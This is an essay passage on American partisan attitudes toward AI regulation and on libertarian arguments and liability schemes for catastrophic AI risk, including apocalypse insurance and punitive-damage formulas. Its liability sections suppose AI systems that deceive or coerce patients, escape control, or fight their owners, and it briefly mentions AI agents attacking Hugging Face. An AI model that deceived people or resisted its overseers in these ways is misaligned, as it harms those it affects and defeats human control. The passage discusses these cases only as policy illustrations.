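Among local officials in the United States, by contrast, Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers to most questions about what AI would do, but they differed on whether the government should regulate it. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Large majorities of the officials expected more surveillance and misinformation, and about half expected threats to American democracy.

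| Officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| All officials | 56% | 74% |

Democrats were also more supportive of most of the specific policies in the survey, including rules to make AI systems safe and fair, stronger antitrust law, higher corporate taxes and subsidies for workers whose wages fall. AI has revived old disputes between the parties over many of these policies.

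Here the parties have similar expectations of AI's effects but differ over regulation, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg found that ideology made little difference to support for it. The wording of the questions probably explains some of the conflict between these findings. People can agree that AI "requires regulation" while hoping that courts, insurers or industry bodies will supply it, but the officials were asked whether the *government* should. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because left and right differed only modestly in the seven-country experiment even when the choice was between governments and firms.

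The respondents were different too. Politicians' views on the role of government are likely to be more consistent than most voters', because politicians have to defend the party platform they run on. About six in seven people in the experiment also lived outside the United States, so an effect of ideology that exists only among Americans could easily disappear in the average.

The worked example about liberals and libertarians offers a more general way to reconcile the findings. Two groups can see the same danger but differ in how much danger they require before they accept a rule. Within each party, people who see more risk would then be more likely to support regulation, but members of different parties who see the same risk could still disagree. If the danger seemed greater, more people in both parties would support regulation.

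Between 2022 and 2023, the share of officials who expected AI's effects up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Support for regulation rose by 25 points among Republicans and by 9 among Democrats, more of whom already supported it. As a share of those who had not supported regulation in 2022, the increases were about 44% for Republicans and 36% for Democrats. The release of ChatGPT is the obvious cause, though Hatz and colleagues could not rule out other events in the same year.

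Ideology could also matter mostly among people who are already worried about AI. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany using a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers help to predict which others. Views on regulation followed political orientation fairly closely among people who saw AI as a risk, and more technical considerations among those who saw it as an opportunity.

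If this holds elsewhere, a survey that averages worried and unworried people together will understate how much politics matters to advocates, who are nearly all worried. The German study measured politics by how people intended to vote. Its model allowed for political orientation to influence opinions about AI but not the reverse, so it can't show whether fear of AI changes people's politics.

### American voters since 2025

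Polls of the American public give mixed evidence that depends largely on the question. In April 2025 political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, described the parties as "of one mind" on regulation, although 66% of Democrats wanted the government to regulate AI strictly and only 54% of Republicans did. The parties differed more on strict regulation (12 points) than on the threat to humanity (7 points), as the threshold explanation would predict.

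The researchers reported that party had no significant effect once they controlled for other characteristics, including ideology. Most American liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, so controlling for ideology removes much of the difference between the parties. The result shows that party adds little beyond ideology, but politics could still have an influence.

Pew has asked the same question for longer, and its results suggest that this worry isn't tied to one party. In 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By June 2026, the figures were 49% for Republicans and 56% for Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026).

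| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 45% | 45% | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats | 31% | 31% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

Most of the recent change in concern about AI came from liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were concerned rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while it barely changed among moderates in both parties. The share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 58% to 75% in two years, while the Republican share stayed close to 70%.

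The party more worried about AI changed within five years, so the fear probably doesn't come from a fixed feature of conservative or liberal beliefs. It's more likely that committed partisans follow their leaders. Democratic concern was flat between 2023 and 2024 and rose only afterwards, around the time Donald Trump returned to office and began to resist limits on the industry. This explanation is a guess from the timing, and the sample of 3,488 adults in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) can't show why anyone changed their mind. Being uneasy about AI in daily life is also very different from having a high p(doom).

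In 2023 Republican voters were 13 points more likely than Democratic voters to be mainly concerned about AI, yet Republican local officials were 16 points less likely than Democratic ones to want the government to regulate it. Comparing voters with officials is imperfect, but the difference is hard to explain if support for regulation depends only on concern about AI.

In the latest national poll, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said that AI was developing too fast (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Most people in both parties thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. Republicans put more weight on economic growth and on competing with countries such as China, so they had more reasons to tolerate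 fast development despite their worries.

Majorities of both parties favour regulating AI when pollsters ask about it directly, but the gap between the parties varies a good deal from poll to poll. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a survey of 1,002 registered voters. *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, gives national figures. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026) reports a University of Georgia poll of 1,000 likely voters in the state.

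| Poll | Date | Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program for Public Consultation | Published July 2026 | New AI programs that make critical decisions, such as on hiring or insurance claims, should have to pass a government test | 82% | 78% | 4 |
| Fox News | May 2026 | Protecting the public should come before promoting innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Program for Public Consultation | Published July 2026 | A new federal agency should monitor and regulate AI | 85% | 79% | 6 |
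| Eichen and colleagues | April 2025 | The government should regulate AI strictly | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | October 2026, Georgia only | The government should do more to regulate AI, instead of companies regulating themselves | 82% | 61% | 21 |

The gaps are smallest on questions that describe a concrete task or a goal few people would reject. The largest gap is on a question that sets government against business, an issue on which the parties have long disagreed. The timing may also have widened that gap. The Georgia interviews took place shortly after Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would police itself, so the three in five Republicans who wanted the government to do more were also disagreeing with their president.

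The University of Maryland researchers tested these policies in competitive states and districts because earlier surveys had found majorities for them in both parties. The support is real, but it can't show how much the parties agree about AI regulation in general, because the policies were chosen for their popularity with both sides. This is another selection effect, in the choice of questions rather than the choice of people.

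Support for international agreements on AI can vary greatly with the wording of the question, especially among Republicans. When Fox News asked whether the United States should coordinate its AI rules with other countries or act independently, six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently and six in ten Democrats preferred to coordinate. Yet the Program for Public Consultation found that large majorities of both parties favoured working with other nations on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs. Many Republicans apparently dislike tying American policy to foreign governments but will accept a treaty when told what it would do.

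## The libertarian argument for restricting AI

Libertarians, unlike most people, need a theory of when state coercion is justified before they can support a law or treaty on AI. Libertarians who support regulating AI risk argue either that building superintelligence violates other people's rights, or that the usual bad effects of government would be useful in this case. A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the other.

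### Risking other people's lives

The argument from rights has five steps:

1. Everyone has a right not to be killed.
2. Exposing people to a serious risk of death also violates that right, unless they agree to it or receive compensation.
3. Companies trying to build superintelligence expose everyone on Earth to a serious risk of death.
4. These companies have neither asked for everyone's agreement nor paid them.
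5. People may use force to stop a violation of rights, through the state if no better means exists.

If all five are true, a government that shuts down a frontier AI project is acting much as it would against a burglar. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, makes almost the same comparison under his forum name, So8res. He writes that it is "just theft with extra steps" when someone takes huge risks, keeps the winnings and leaves other people with the losses.

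Libertarians rarely dispute the right not to be killed, but it is harder to show that a risk can violate that right even when nobody gets hurt. The philosopher Robert Nozick spent much of a chapter on that problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known academic defence of libertarianism. He was answering anarchists, who say that a state violates rights when it stops people from enforcing their own. He replied, as the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains, that people who enforce their rights privately put their neighbours at enormous risk. The dominant protection agency may therefore forbid them to do it, as long as it compensates them. Nozick's defence of having any state at all relies on this power to forbid risky acts, so a follower who denied the power would also lose the argument for police and courts.

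Nozick pictured a boundary around each person and asked how likely an act must be to cross it before the act counts as a violation. One answer is to multiply the probability of a harm by its size and forbid any act whose expected harm reaches a fixed limit. But believers in natural rights hold that stealing even a penny is a violation, so the limit can't be higher than a penny. Suppose a life is worth $10 million. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone then has an expected cost of one cent, and a limit that low could forbid driving past a pedestrian. Nozick couldn't find a principled place to draw the line, and he thought nobody else had either.

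The word "serious" in the second step therefore has no agreed meaning. This matters a good deal to someone who puts p(doom) at one in 10,000, but little to someone who puts it at 20%, since hardly anyone would accept a one-in-five chance of killing a bystander.

Nozick listed three ways to treat a risky act:

- forbid it, and punish it even if no harm follows or the culprit pays for the harm;
- allow it if the person responsible pays whoever gets hurt;
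- allow it if the person responsible pays everyone exposed to the risk, hurt or not.

Paying only the victims is much easier to organise, but it fails when the victim dies. Nozick suggested a partial remedy in which people sell, while alive, the right to the payment their estates would receive. This would also fail if humanity went extinct, so AI developers would have to pay everyone in advance or stop. Nozick warned that paying everyone exposed would be enormously cumbersome even for everyday risks. One of Soares's readers added that some people would refuse any sum, so a single rich holdout could block a project. The insurance Soares proposes faces both problems.

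The legal scholar Charles Fried had proposed a simpler arrangement, which Nozick also discussed, in which people agree to let one another impose the normal risks of life. Motorists endanger each other about equally, so each gains from the agreement. Almost nobody can impose a comparable risk on an AI company's staff in return, though the companies' defenders could answer that everyone stands to share in the medicines and wealth that AI could produce.

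Forbidding a risky act also disadvantages the person who wanted to do it. Nozick's example was an epileptic who might drive for a lifetime without harming anyone, and who loses an important part of ordinary life if others forbid him to drive. Nozick thought such people deserve compensation, but he didn't think the same of a man who wants to play Russian roulette on others, or a manufacturer whose efficient new process endangers nearby residents. Training a frontier model seems closer to the manufacturer's case, since few people do it and nobody needs to do it to live normally.

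A review of Nozick's *Anarchy, State and Utopia* in the libertarian magazine *Reason* described a case even closer to AI, in which a machine on its owner's land probably won't blow up but would destroy the whole neighbourhood if it did. Under Nozick's general rule, the neighbours could forbid the machine if they compensated the owner for the disadvantage. The reviewer left readers to judge whether Nozick had justified the rule. In *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, Rabinowitz (1978) judged Nozick's solution "radically mistaken".

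Stricter libertarians would reject the approach altogether. The economist Murray Rothbard, who wanted no state at all, argued in *The Ethics of Liberty* that only a palpable, immediate and direct threat justifies force. He feared that acting on vague future threats would excuse any tyranny, and extinction caused by an AI system that nobody has built yet is a vague future threat. Matt Zwolinski, a philosopher sympathetic to libertarianism, considers this a fault in the theory. A ban on aggression that doesn't specify how much risk counts as aggression can't deal with ordinary accidents either.

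Soares's readers argued over much the same point. One objected that punishing people for harm they are only expected to cause gives lawmakers a discretion they could use against many harmless activities. Another replied that nobody has to wait for a punch to land before grabbing the attacker's arm. If a man learns that his neighbour has ordered strychnine and filled a diary with plans to poison him, he may act before the poison is served. The comparison is limited because the neighbour means to kill and the diary would convince anyone, whereas AI developers don't intend to kill anyone and experts disagree about the danger.

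Even if force is permissible, it doesn't follow that a state should use it. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that the answer depends on how far the harm reaches. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, he would normally leave the matter to them and the company. If it endangers bystanders, cities and countries can try different laws. If it can kill people on the other side of the planet, governments have to negotiate a treaty. He grants that a treaty rests on force, but finds force more tolerable when people can learn the rules and avoid it. Soares would prefer a voluntary arrangement in which nobody trades with companies that can't cover their risks. Since no such arrangement exists, he asks existing states to enforce a global shutdown "as a last resort".

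### Slowness as a benefit

RobertM's 2023 argument is about outcomes and can do without any theory of rights:

1. Regulation usually slows an industry, because it makes research and business more expensive.
2. Slower progress is normally a loss.
3. If AI continues at its present pace, it will probably kill everyone before researchers learn how to align it.
4. More time would improve their chances of learning.
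5. Slowing AI down is therefore worth the loss.

Opponents of regulation often agree with the first two steps. Yun (2024), in *The Folly of AI Regulation*, warned that a rule can prevent the harm it targets and still leave society worse off by dampening innovation. RobertM also expects regulation to dampen innovation, but wants it to do so.

His argument requires little faith in officials. He doesn't expect compulsory tests to catch a misaligned superintelligence, or governments to solve ethics. A clumsy rule might be enough if it made large training runs slower or more expensive. He agrees that governments mess up whatever they touch, but this doesn't undermine his argument because he thinks they do so in fairly predictable ways. He accepts that some interventions would speed up AI, and he wouldn't support those.

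The argument requires pessimism. RobertM points out that someone who thinks doom is the default could expect a law to make things worse nine times out of ten and still be right to support it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a law has a 10% chance of helping and a 90% chance of hurting, and two people disagree about humanity's chance of survival without it.

| | Survival without the law | If the law helps | If the law hurts | Average with the law |
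|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 5% | 60% | 2% | 7.8% |
| Optimist | 80% | 95% | 77% | 78.8% |

The pessimist should support the law and the optimist should oppose it, although both expect it to fail nine times in ten and to lower the chance of survival by three percentage points when it does. They differ in how much they think that chance can improve. With a 90% chance of losing three points, the law is worthwhile only if it gains more than 27 points when it works. The optimist has only 20 points left to gain, so no law with those odds and that loss could be worthwhile to them, or to anyone who puts survival without the law at 73% or higher.

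RobertM's libertarian has to believe both that humanity is probably doomed and that some law could change its prospects a lot. If success raised the pessimist's figure from 5% to only 20%, the average with the law would be 3.8%, and the law would be a mistake. Someone who thinks governments can't improve the prospects that much has no reason to ask for their help.

Besides the selection effect, motivated reasoning may also make libertarian advocates look pessimistic. A libertarian who feels that AI is dangerous, but can justify coercion only against near-certain death, has a motive to raise their estimate of the risk until it justifies restricting AI, whereas a liberal who thinks a 5% risk is reason enough does not.

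### Surviving under a dictatorship

The table treats all outcomes in which humanity survives as equally good. Drake Thomas, who gave RobertM feedback on a draft, offered a counterexample in which they differ. In his example, if the government stays out, AI arrives in ten years, with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a utopia led by technology executives. With regulation, AI takes 20 years and the chance that it is aligned rises to 20%, but three-quarters of the worlds with aligned AI become authoritarian dystopias, so the chance of a good outcome falls to 5%. Someone who believed these numbers would oppose regulation, even though it makes the technical problem more likely to be solved.

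The result depends on how bad the dictatorships are. If living in one were at least a third as good as living in the utopia, regulation would do at least as well as no regulation, because the 15% of worlds that end in dictatorship would make up for the missing 5%. Anyone who thinks permanent dictatorship is worse than extinction will be more opposed to regulation than Thomas's example implies. His example also favors the companies by assuming that every aligned world without regulation turns out well. If half of those worlds ended in corporate tyranny instead, regulation would make no difference to the number of good outcomes.

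RobertM dismissed the general complaint that regulation centralises power, writing that he wasn't sure what the actual argument was. One reader told him that he should be able to state it. Thomas's example states the argument fairly well, and libertarians were worrying about it before the current wave of AI. In *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer (2020) wrote that he had only recently found an argument against libertarianism that was hard to answer, which was that existential risk seemed to call for "a pretty intrusive state".

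Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, expects an intrusive state to make the danger from AI worse. He argues that governments will want AI for weapons, propaganda and predictive policing, and that limits on private companies won't stop governments from racing one another. He cites nuclear technology as a precedent, where governments' strict regulation held back civilian power while they raced to build the most dangerous weapons in history. On this view, regulation may slow AI overall while giving a relative advantage to its worst uses.

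David Mathers, a reader of the essay, replied that the amount of government is not a single quantity. A state can leave AI companies alone and still spend lavishly on military AI, so leaving them alone is no protection against it. He added that as long as companies do the basic science, anything that slows them also slows the armed forces that use their work. The reply is convincing as long as commercial laboratories lead. It would be much weaker if a government responded to a ban on private training by starting its own secret project, so libertarians should care that Yudkowsky's proposed halt would bind governments too.

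### Regulatory capture

Capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, or another organised group, instead of the public. An expensive licence may suit a large AI company if it keeps smaller rivals out, and campaigners who fear catastrophe can end up allied with firms that profit from the rule. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has long defended what he calls "permissionless innovation", would let people experiment by default and deal with problems as they appear. In *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, the economist likewise appeals to the history of attempts to predict and regulate a technology's effects on society.

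Tabarrok thinks regulatory capture is likely even if the advocates are sincere. Politicians answer to voters in their own country before the next election, while most of the cost of extinction would fall on people in other countries and later generations. Organised groups have more immediate demands. When Sam Altman testified in 2023, senators asked about royalties for local news media and for the singer Garth Brooks. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, and suggested that he may have meant the effect on jobs.

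The essay's most substantial example is the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. Environmentalists got the powers they asked for, but Tabarrok writes that the act now has exemptions for oil and gas and not for solar or wind farms, and for highways and not high-speed rail, so it obstructs the clean energy its supporters want. He expects AI permits to work against their supporters' aims in the same way.

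A reader called tlevin, a self-described former libertarian, answered that one backfiring law doesn't establish what usually happens. Tabarrok would have to show, tlevin argued, that AI rules will resemble the environmental act more than the Clean Air Act or the bans on leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals. Another reader, Mjreard, argued that the realistic alternative to careful advocacy is rarely a libertarian paradise, because governments will pass AI laws anyway, and other interests will write them if people worried about catastrophe stay away. Tabarrok conceded part of this but maintained that fear of AI, once aroused, can be used to support bad policies as well as good ones.

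Tabarrok's critics have the stronger argument about whether to take part, because the senators he mocks were already asking for rules. His evidence is more relevant to the choice between measures. An agency that judges the safety of each new model makes hundreds of decisions that a lobbyist can influence. A ban on training above a fixed amount of computation gives lobbyists fewer decisions to influence, although companies could still fight over the amount. A libertarian who fears regulatory capture may therefore object less to a drastic but simple rule than to a moderate one that depends on officials' judgment.

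Others accept the danger but object to the breadth of the remedy. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, assumes that AI is risky, as electricity and aviation are, and wants any rule to target the point where the risk arises. He objects to giving policymakers broad powers over "AI", the hammer of his title. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many in the Bush*, is also sceptical of most AI regulation, but complains that writers who agree on the need for targeted rules against catastrophe keep opposing the bills that would create them. Agreeing that a narrow bill would be acceptable makes no practical difference if a sceptic finds every actual bill too broad.

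### Emergency powers and early delay

Libertarians also fear that temporary powers will become permanent. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments grow during emergencies and never shrink all the way back. The United States began withholding income tax from wages in 1943 to pay for the Second World War, and the practice continues today. Milton Friedman, later a famous free-market economist, helped design the system and came to regret the size of the government it made possible.

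A halt on AI would be especially prone to this. Unlike a war, it would have no clear end date, because there is no agreed test for whether alignment has been solved. Officials whose authority depended on the emergency would also help decide when it was over. Libertarians would usually propose writing an expiry date into the law.

But an expiry date strengthens a different objection, that an early delay produces little useful research. One of RobertM's readers argued that what matters is the quantity and quality of alignment work, and would rather have ten million researchers for 30 years than ten for 3,000. Good work requires AI systems that resemble the dangerous ones. Stopping semiconductor production for a year in 2003 would have taught almost nobody how to control a modern model, and the reader thought the same was probably true of 2013 and even 2018.

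The 2023 open letter requested a pause on starting to train giant models. The reader considered this the worst kind of delay, because algorithms would keep improving and companies would keep buying chips. If companies knew when the pause would end, they could begin enormous training runs that day, and AI would advance in a sudden jump. During the pause, safety researchers would lack the stronger models they need to test their ideas. The reader was more hopeful about delaying the release of finished models until they passed safety evaluations.

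A short, fixed pause protects people from permanent emergency powers but risks a rush when it ends. An open-ended halt avoids that rush but gives the state a power with no clear limit. Advocates of a halt can reduce this conflict by restricting the supply of chips as well as training runs, though this would require more inspection. Yudkowsky's plan to augment human intelligence also avoids part of the objection about research, because it doesn't require experiments on more capable AI.

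The objection has weakened over time, as the same reader expected. Researchers could study the behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026, which no 2018 system could have produced. Even so, the usefulness of a delay depends on the work done during it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* favours considerable effort to restrain AI, but opposes abandoning technical research in favour of restraint, even if alignment proves difficult.

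Delay may also lead to more deaths. Slightly under 1% of the world's population dies each year. If advanced AI would prevent most of those deaths, a year's delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by nearly one percentage point to benefit people now alive. Someone with a p(doom) of 80% could easily believe that a year's delay would do this, but someone at 2% would need it to remove more than a third of the entire risk. People who care a great deal about future generations would accept a smaller reduction.

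### Sceptics who have moved

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, has changed his position more visibly than most. For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* described one of his early posts as closer to "just go for it" than to any plan for safety. In 2024, after senators published a roadmap centred on innovation, he announced that the AI "safety movement" was dead. From the New World's *Stop Losing on AI Liability* quoted this with approval.

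By March 2026 Cowen wanted what he called "perpetual interference". In a post on his blog, Marginal Revolution (2026), he reasoned that a federal government with no say over AI would eventually seize the whole industry. He concluded that the government should have some control, and feel that it has control, through measures that are at least somewhat useful for safety. In the same month he argued that the United States would lose an arms race if it slowed AI development, because its enemies wouldn't slow theirs.

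That June the government ordered Anthropic to keep its Fable 5 model from anyone who was not an American citizen, and the company could comply only by withdrawing it. Officials believed that users had partly disabled the model's safeguards. In *A Dangerous Turn in AI*, Cowen warned that such a move could cripple progress. He sits on an advisory board at Anthropic, so he wasn't a disinterested observer, but the complaint is consistent with his March post, in which he accepted a little interference to prevent this kind of order. He also signed a statement, discussed in the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. That suggests he takes this possibility seriously without wanting to slow AI development.

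Dean Ball makes the fullest argument for this kind of limited concession. According to Persuasion, he was the main staff author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. After he left the White House, the podcast host Robert Wiblin introduced him as one of the most prominent sceptics of AI regulation. Ball still opposes nearly all such regulation, but in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he makes one exception for catastrophes caused by misuse of AI, such as an attack on hospitals or power plants. He argues that a company worth $800 billion has little reason to prevent $5 trillion of damage, because it would be bankrupt long before it had paid for it all.

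Ball's other motive is fear of the state. He thinks the national-security agencies will try to monopolise frontier AI once they understand it, and he saw a warning in the Department of War's fight with Anthropic over how the military could use the company's models. In his view, libertarians who deny that catastrophic risks exist can only briefly delay government intervention. He thinks they would do better to define the government's role narrowly before an emergency lets others expand it.

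Ball supports regulation without having a high p(doom). He doubts that AI will try to kill or enslave humanity, so neither RobertM's argument nor the table of survival chances applies to him. His reasoning could appeal to many more libertarians, who would need to believe only that AI can do great damage in the wrong hands and that governments will notice. But it supports much less regulation. Ball wants private institutions to stand between the state and the AI companies, and he opposes the bans that Soares and Yudkowsky consider necessary.

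## Liability, insurance or a halt: what libertarians propose

Ball and Soares want very different rules, but neither wants to depend on an agency that decides whether each new model is safe enough. People who distrust regulators doubt that the agency's staff would know enough to decide, and they fear regulatory capture. Both problems shrink if officials have little to decide. The law could let companies take risks if they pay for them, or it could impose a flat ban that inspectors can enforce by counting chips.

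Someone has to estimate the danger before anyone can charge for it. The proposals differ mainly in who does this, and several would leave it to a market, a jury or an insurer instead of an official.

### Apocalypse insurance

Soares described the purest version of a price in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, which he posted on LessWrong as So8res on 28 November 2023. His reasoning goes like this:

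1. People who harm bystanders should pay for the harm.
2. Some people can't pay for the harm they might cause, so they should pool their money. If each of a hundred factory owners has a 1% chance of causing damage worth ten times their wealth, a tenth of everyone's wealth covers the average loss.
3. Ordinary insurance pays after the disaster. Nobody would survive extinction to make a claim, so an insurer could sell cover against it for almost nothing, and the premium would deter no one.
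4. A company that risks everyone's life must therefore pay before it takes the risk, and pay the people it endangers.
5. If it can't afford to, it must stop.

This is more like buying permission than insurance, despite the name. Soares compares it with air travel. Aeroplanes have a tiny chance of falling on the people below, and a strict libertarian could charge airlines for that risk, which would give them a reason to build safer planes.

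The size of the bill depends on the value assigned to a life. American regulators use roughly $13 million for a "statistical life", a figure derived from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The United States has about 340 million people, so at that rate the death of everyone in the country would cost about $4,400 trillion.

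| Chance of killing everyone in the United States | Total payment | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | $4.4 billion | $13 |
| 0.38% | $17 trillion | $49,000 |
| 1% | $44 trillion | $130,000 |
| 20% | $880 trillion | $2.6 million |

A large AI company could pay the first of these bills, but the third exceeds the annual GDP of the United States. These figures are probably too low, because someone who would accept $130 for a one-in-100,000 risk might well refuse $130,000 for a risk a thousand times greater.

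They also leave out everyone outside the United States, though Soares would pay all the people at risk. At $13 million each for eight billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction costs about $104 billion instead of $4.4 billion. A company with an even chance of earning $100 billion would find the gamble worthwhile if it had to pay only Americans, but ruinous if it had to pay everyone. Soares doesn't settle whether future generations count too. His ideal premium would reflect the value of the whole future that extinction would destroy, which would make almost any risk unaffordable.

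He suggests that large real-money prediction markets could estimate the probability and insurance actuaries could set the premiums. But prediction markets have the same flaw as ordinary insurance, because traders who correctly bet on extinction can't collect. They therefore have little reason to push the price up to the probability they believe is right. One of his readers doubted that guaranteed payments could reveal the right price either. The reader wondered about adapting bets that pay the pessimist before the predicted apocalypse, but couldn't work out how.

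The same reader took the table's 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 from superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. The reader valued the world at 20 years of its economic output and calculated that the industry would owe about $100 billion a year until 2100. At a 20% risk, it would owe roughly 50 times more. Apocalypse insurance takes the decision away from a regulator, but people who disagree about p(doom) would still disagree about the price.

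Another reader pointed to a disaster the scheme wouldn't cover. AI systems might outcompete people at every job until humans owned nothing, without ever attacking anyone. Libertarians usually think a firm owes nothing to rivals it beats fairly, so it is hard to see what AI companies would owe in that case.

Soares would allow companies to pay partly in shares of the wealth that AI creates, and to borrow against their future success. He asks for a global shutdown because he thinks the world can't organise any such arrangement. He spent years on technical research partly because he didn't expect governments to help, and he turned to them when the research failed to produce a solution. States have occasionally cooperated against a common danger, as they did over nuclear weapons. The shutdown also departs from his principles less than it may appear, because at the level of risk he believes in,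 no developer could pay the price he would set, and the same projects would stop.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil's liability proposal relies on existing courts. Weil is a law professor at Touro University who used to campaign for a carbon tax, and his argument doesn't depend on libertarian principles. The proposal appeals to people who distrust regulators because it doesn't require officials to know how to make AI safe. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he allowed that his interviewer might know better than the people at OpenAI, but added, "I don't think Congress knows better."

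Weil would use tort law, under which people sue those who injure them. American courts normally ask whether the defendant was careless, but for advanced AI he would apply strict liability, which doesn't require carelessness. In the magazine Noema, he compares advanced AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite.

Ordinary damages would be useless after human extinction. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore wants courts to "pull forward" the liability for such a disaster. When an AI system causes an accident that could have gone much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked.

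Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the formula for one injured person's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm for which nobody could obtain compensation, such as extinction. It is the probability of each such outcome multiplied by its cost, as a reasonable developer would have estimated it when training or releasing the system.
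- CP is the plaintiff's ordinary compensation.
- CT is the total expected harm for which courts could award compensation.
- EP is the "elasticity" of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halved the expected injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they would cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable injuries.

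The first fraction divides the damages according to how badly each person suffered, and the second shifts them towards the injuries that reveal the most about the danger.

Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial, can't find enough volunteers honestly, and deceives or coerces people into taking a risky drug. Suppose that releasing the system created a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone in the United States, so that N is $4.4 billion. Suppose also that patients suffered $50 million of harm, of which $20 million fell on patients who were deceived and $30 million on patients hurt by a clerical error. Preventing deception would do a lot to prevent a catastrophe (an elasticity of 0.8), but preventing clerical errors would do little (0.05). The average elasticity, weighted by harm, is 0.35.

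| | Deceived patient | Patient hurt by a clerical error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary compensation (CP) | $2 million | $2 million |
| Share of all compensable harm (CP / CT) | 4% | 4% |
| Relative elasticity (EP / EA) | 2.29 | 0.14 |
| Punitive damages (S) | $402 million | $25 million |

If every patient sued, the punitive damages would total $4.4 billion. The developer would therefore gain far more from making the system honest than from improving its record-keeping.

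CT is ambiguous in a way that changes the result. Weil defines it as expected harm, but he also writes that estimating it means finding out how much harm the system did. Suppose the trial had only a 10% chance of going wrong. Dividing by the actual harm of $50 million makes the developer pay $4.4 billion one time in ten, or $440 million on average, which is a tenth of the risk it created. Dividing by the expected harm of $5 million makes the bill ten times larger when an accident happens, so the average payment matches the risk. Only this second reading achieves Weil's stated aim that developers should expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause, but it produces a bill of $44 billion for a one-in-a-million risk.

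American law would also have to change. Courts currently award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary compensation. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more would rarely be acceptable. The deceived patient's award is about 200 times the compensation. A statute could remove the recklessness requirement but not the constitutional limit.

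### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson had suggested a similar scheme earlier and wanted to give juries less to estimate. He is less worried than many about "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that it escapes control, and he wanted a policy that would cost little if the risk proved small. Hanson's *Foom Liability* assumes that for every such disaster there would be many near misses, and sets damages by counting how closely an accident resembled one:

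D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to victims, and legislators would choose M (above 0) and F (above 1) in advance. N is the number of conditions, out of eight, that helped to cause the harm, which differs from Weil's N. Seven of the conditions are that the system was improving itself, acting as an agent, working across a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceiving people, greatly changing its values, fighting its owners for control, and stealing property. The eighth is that its owners were negligent in monitoring it.

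In the clinical trial example, H is $50 million, M is $10 million and F is 3. If a jury found that the system acted as an agent, that it deceived people and that its owners failed to monitor it, the damages would be $60 million × 3³, or $1.6 billion. If the jury also found that the system worked on a wide range of tasks, the damages would triple to $4.9 billion. If it found that all eight conditions were met, they would be almost $400 billion.

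Weil objects that the formula is arbitrary, that it gives the eight conditions equal weight, and that many of them are matters of degree. A jury would have to decide, for example, whether a partly self-improving system counted as self-improving. The objection is sound, because one doubtful answer can triple the award. But juries can answer Hanson's questions by looking at what happened, whereas Weil's formula requires an estimate of the probability of extinction. Weil accepts that a legislature could write a simple formula into law if someone found a good one, but doubts that anyone has yet.

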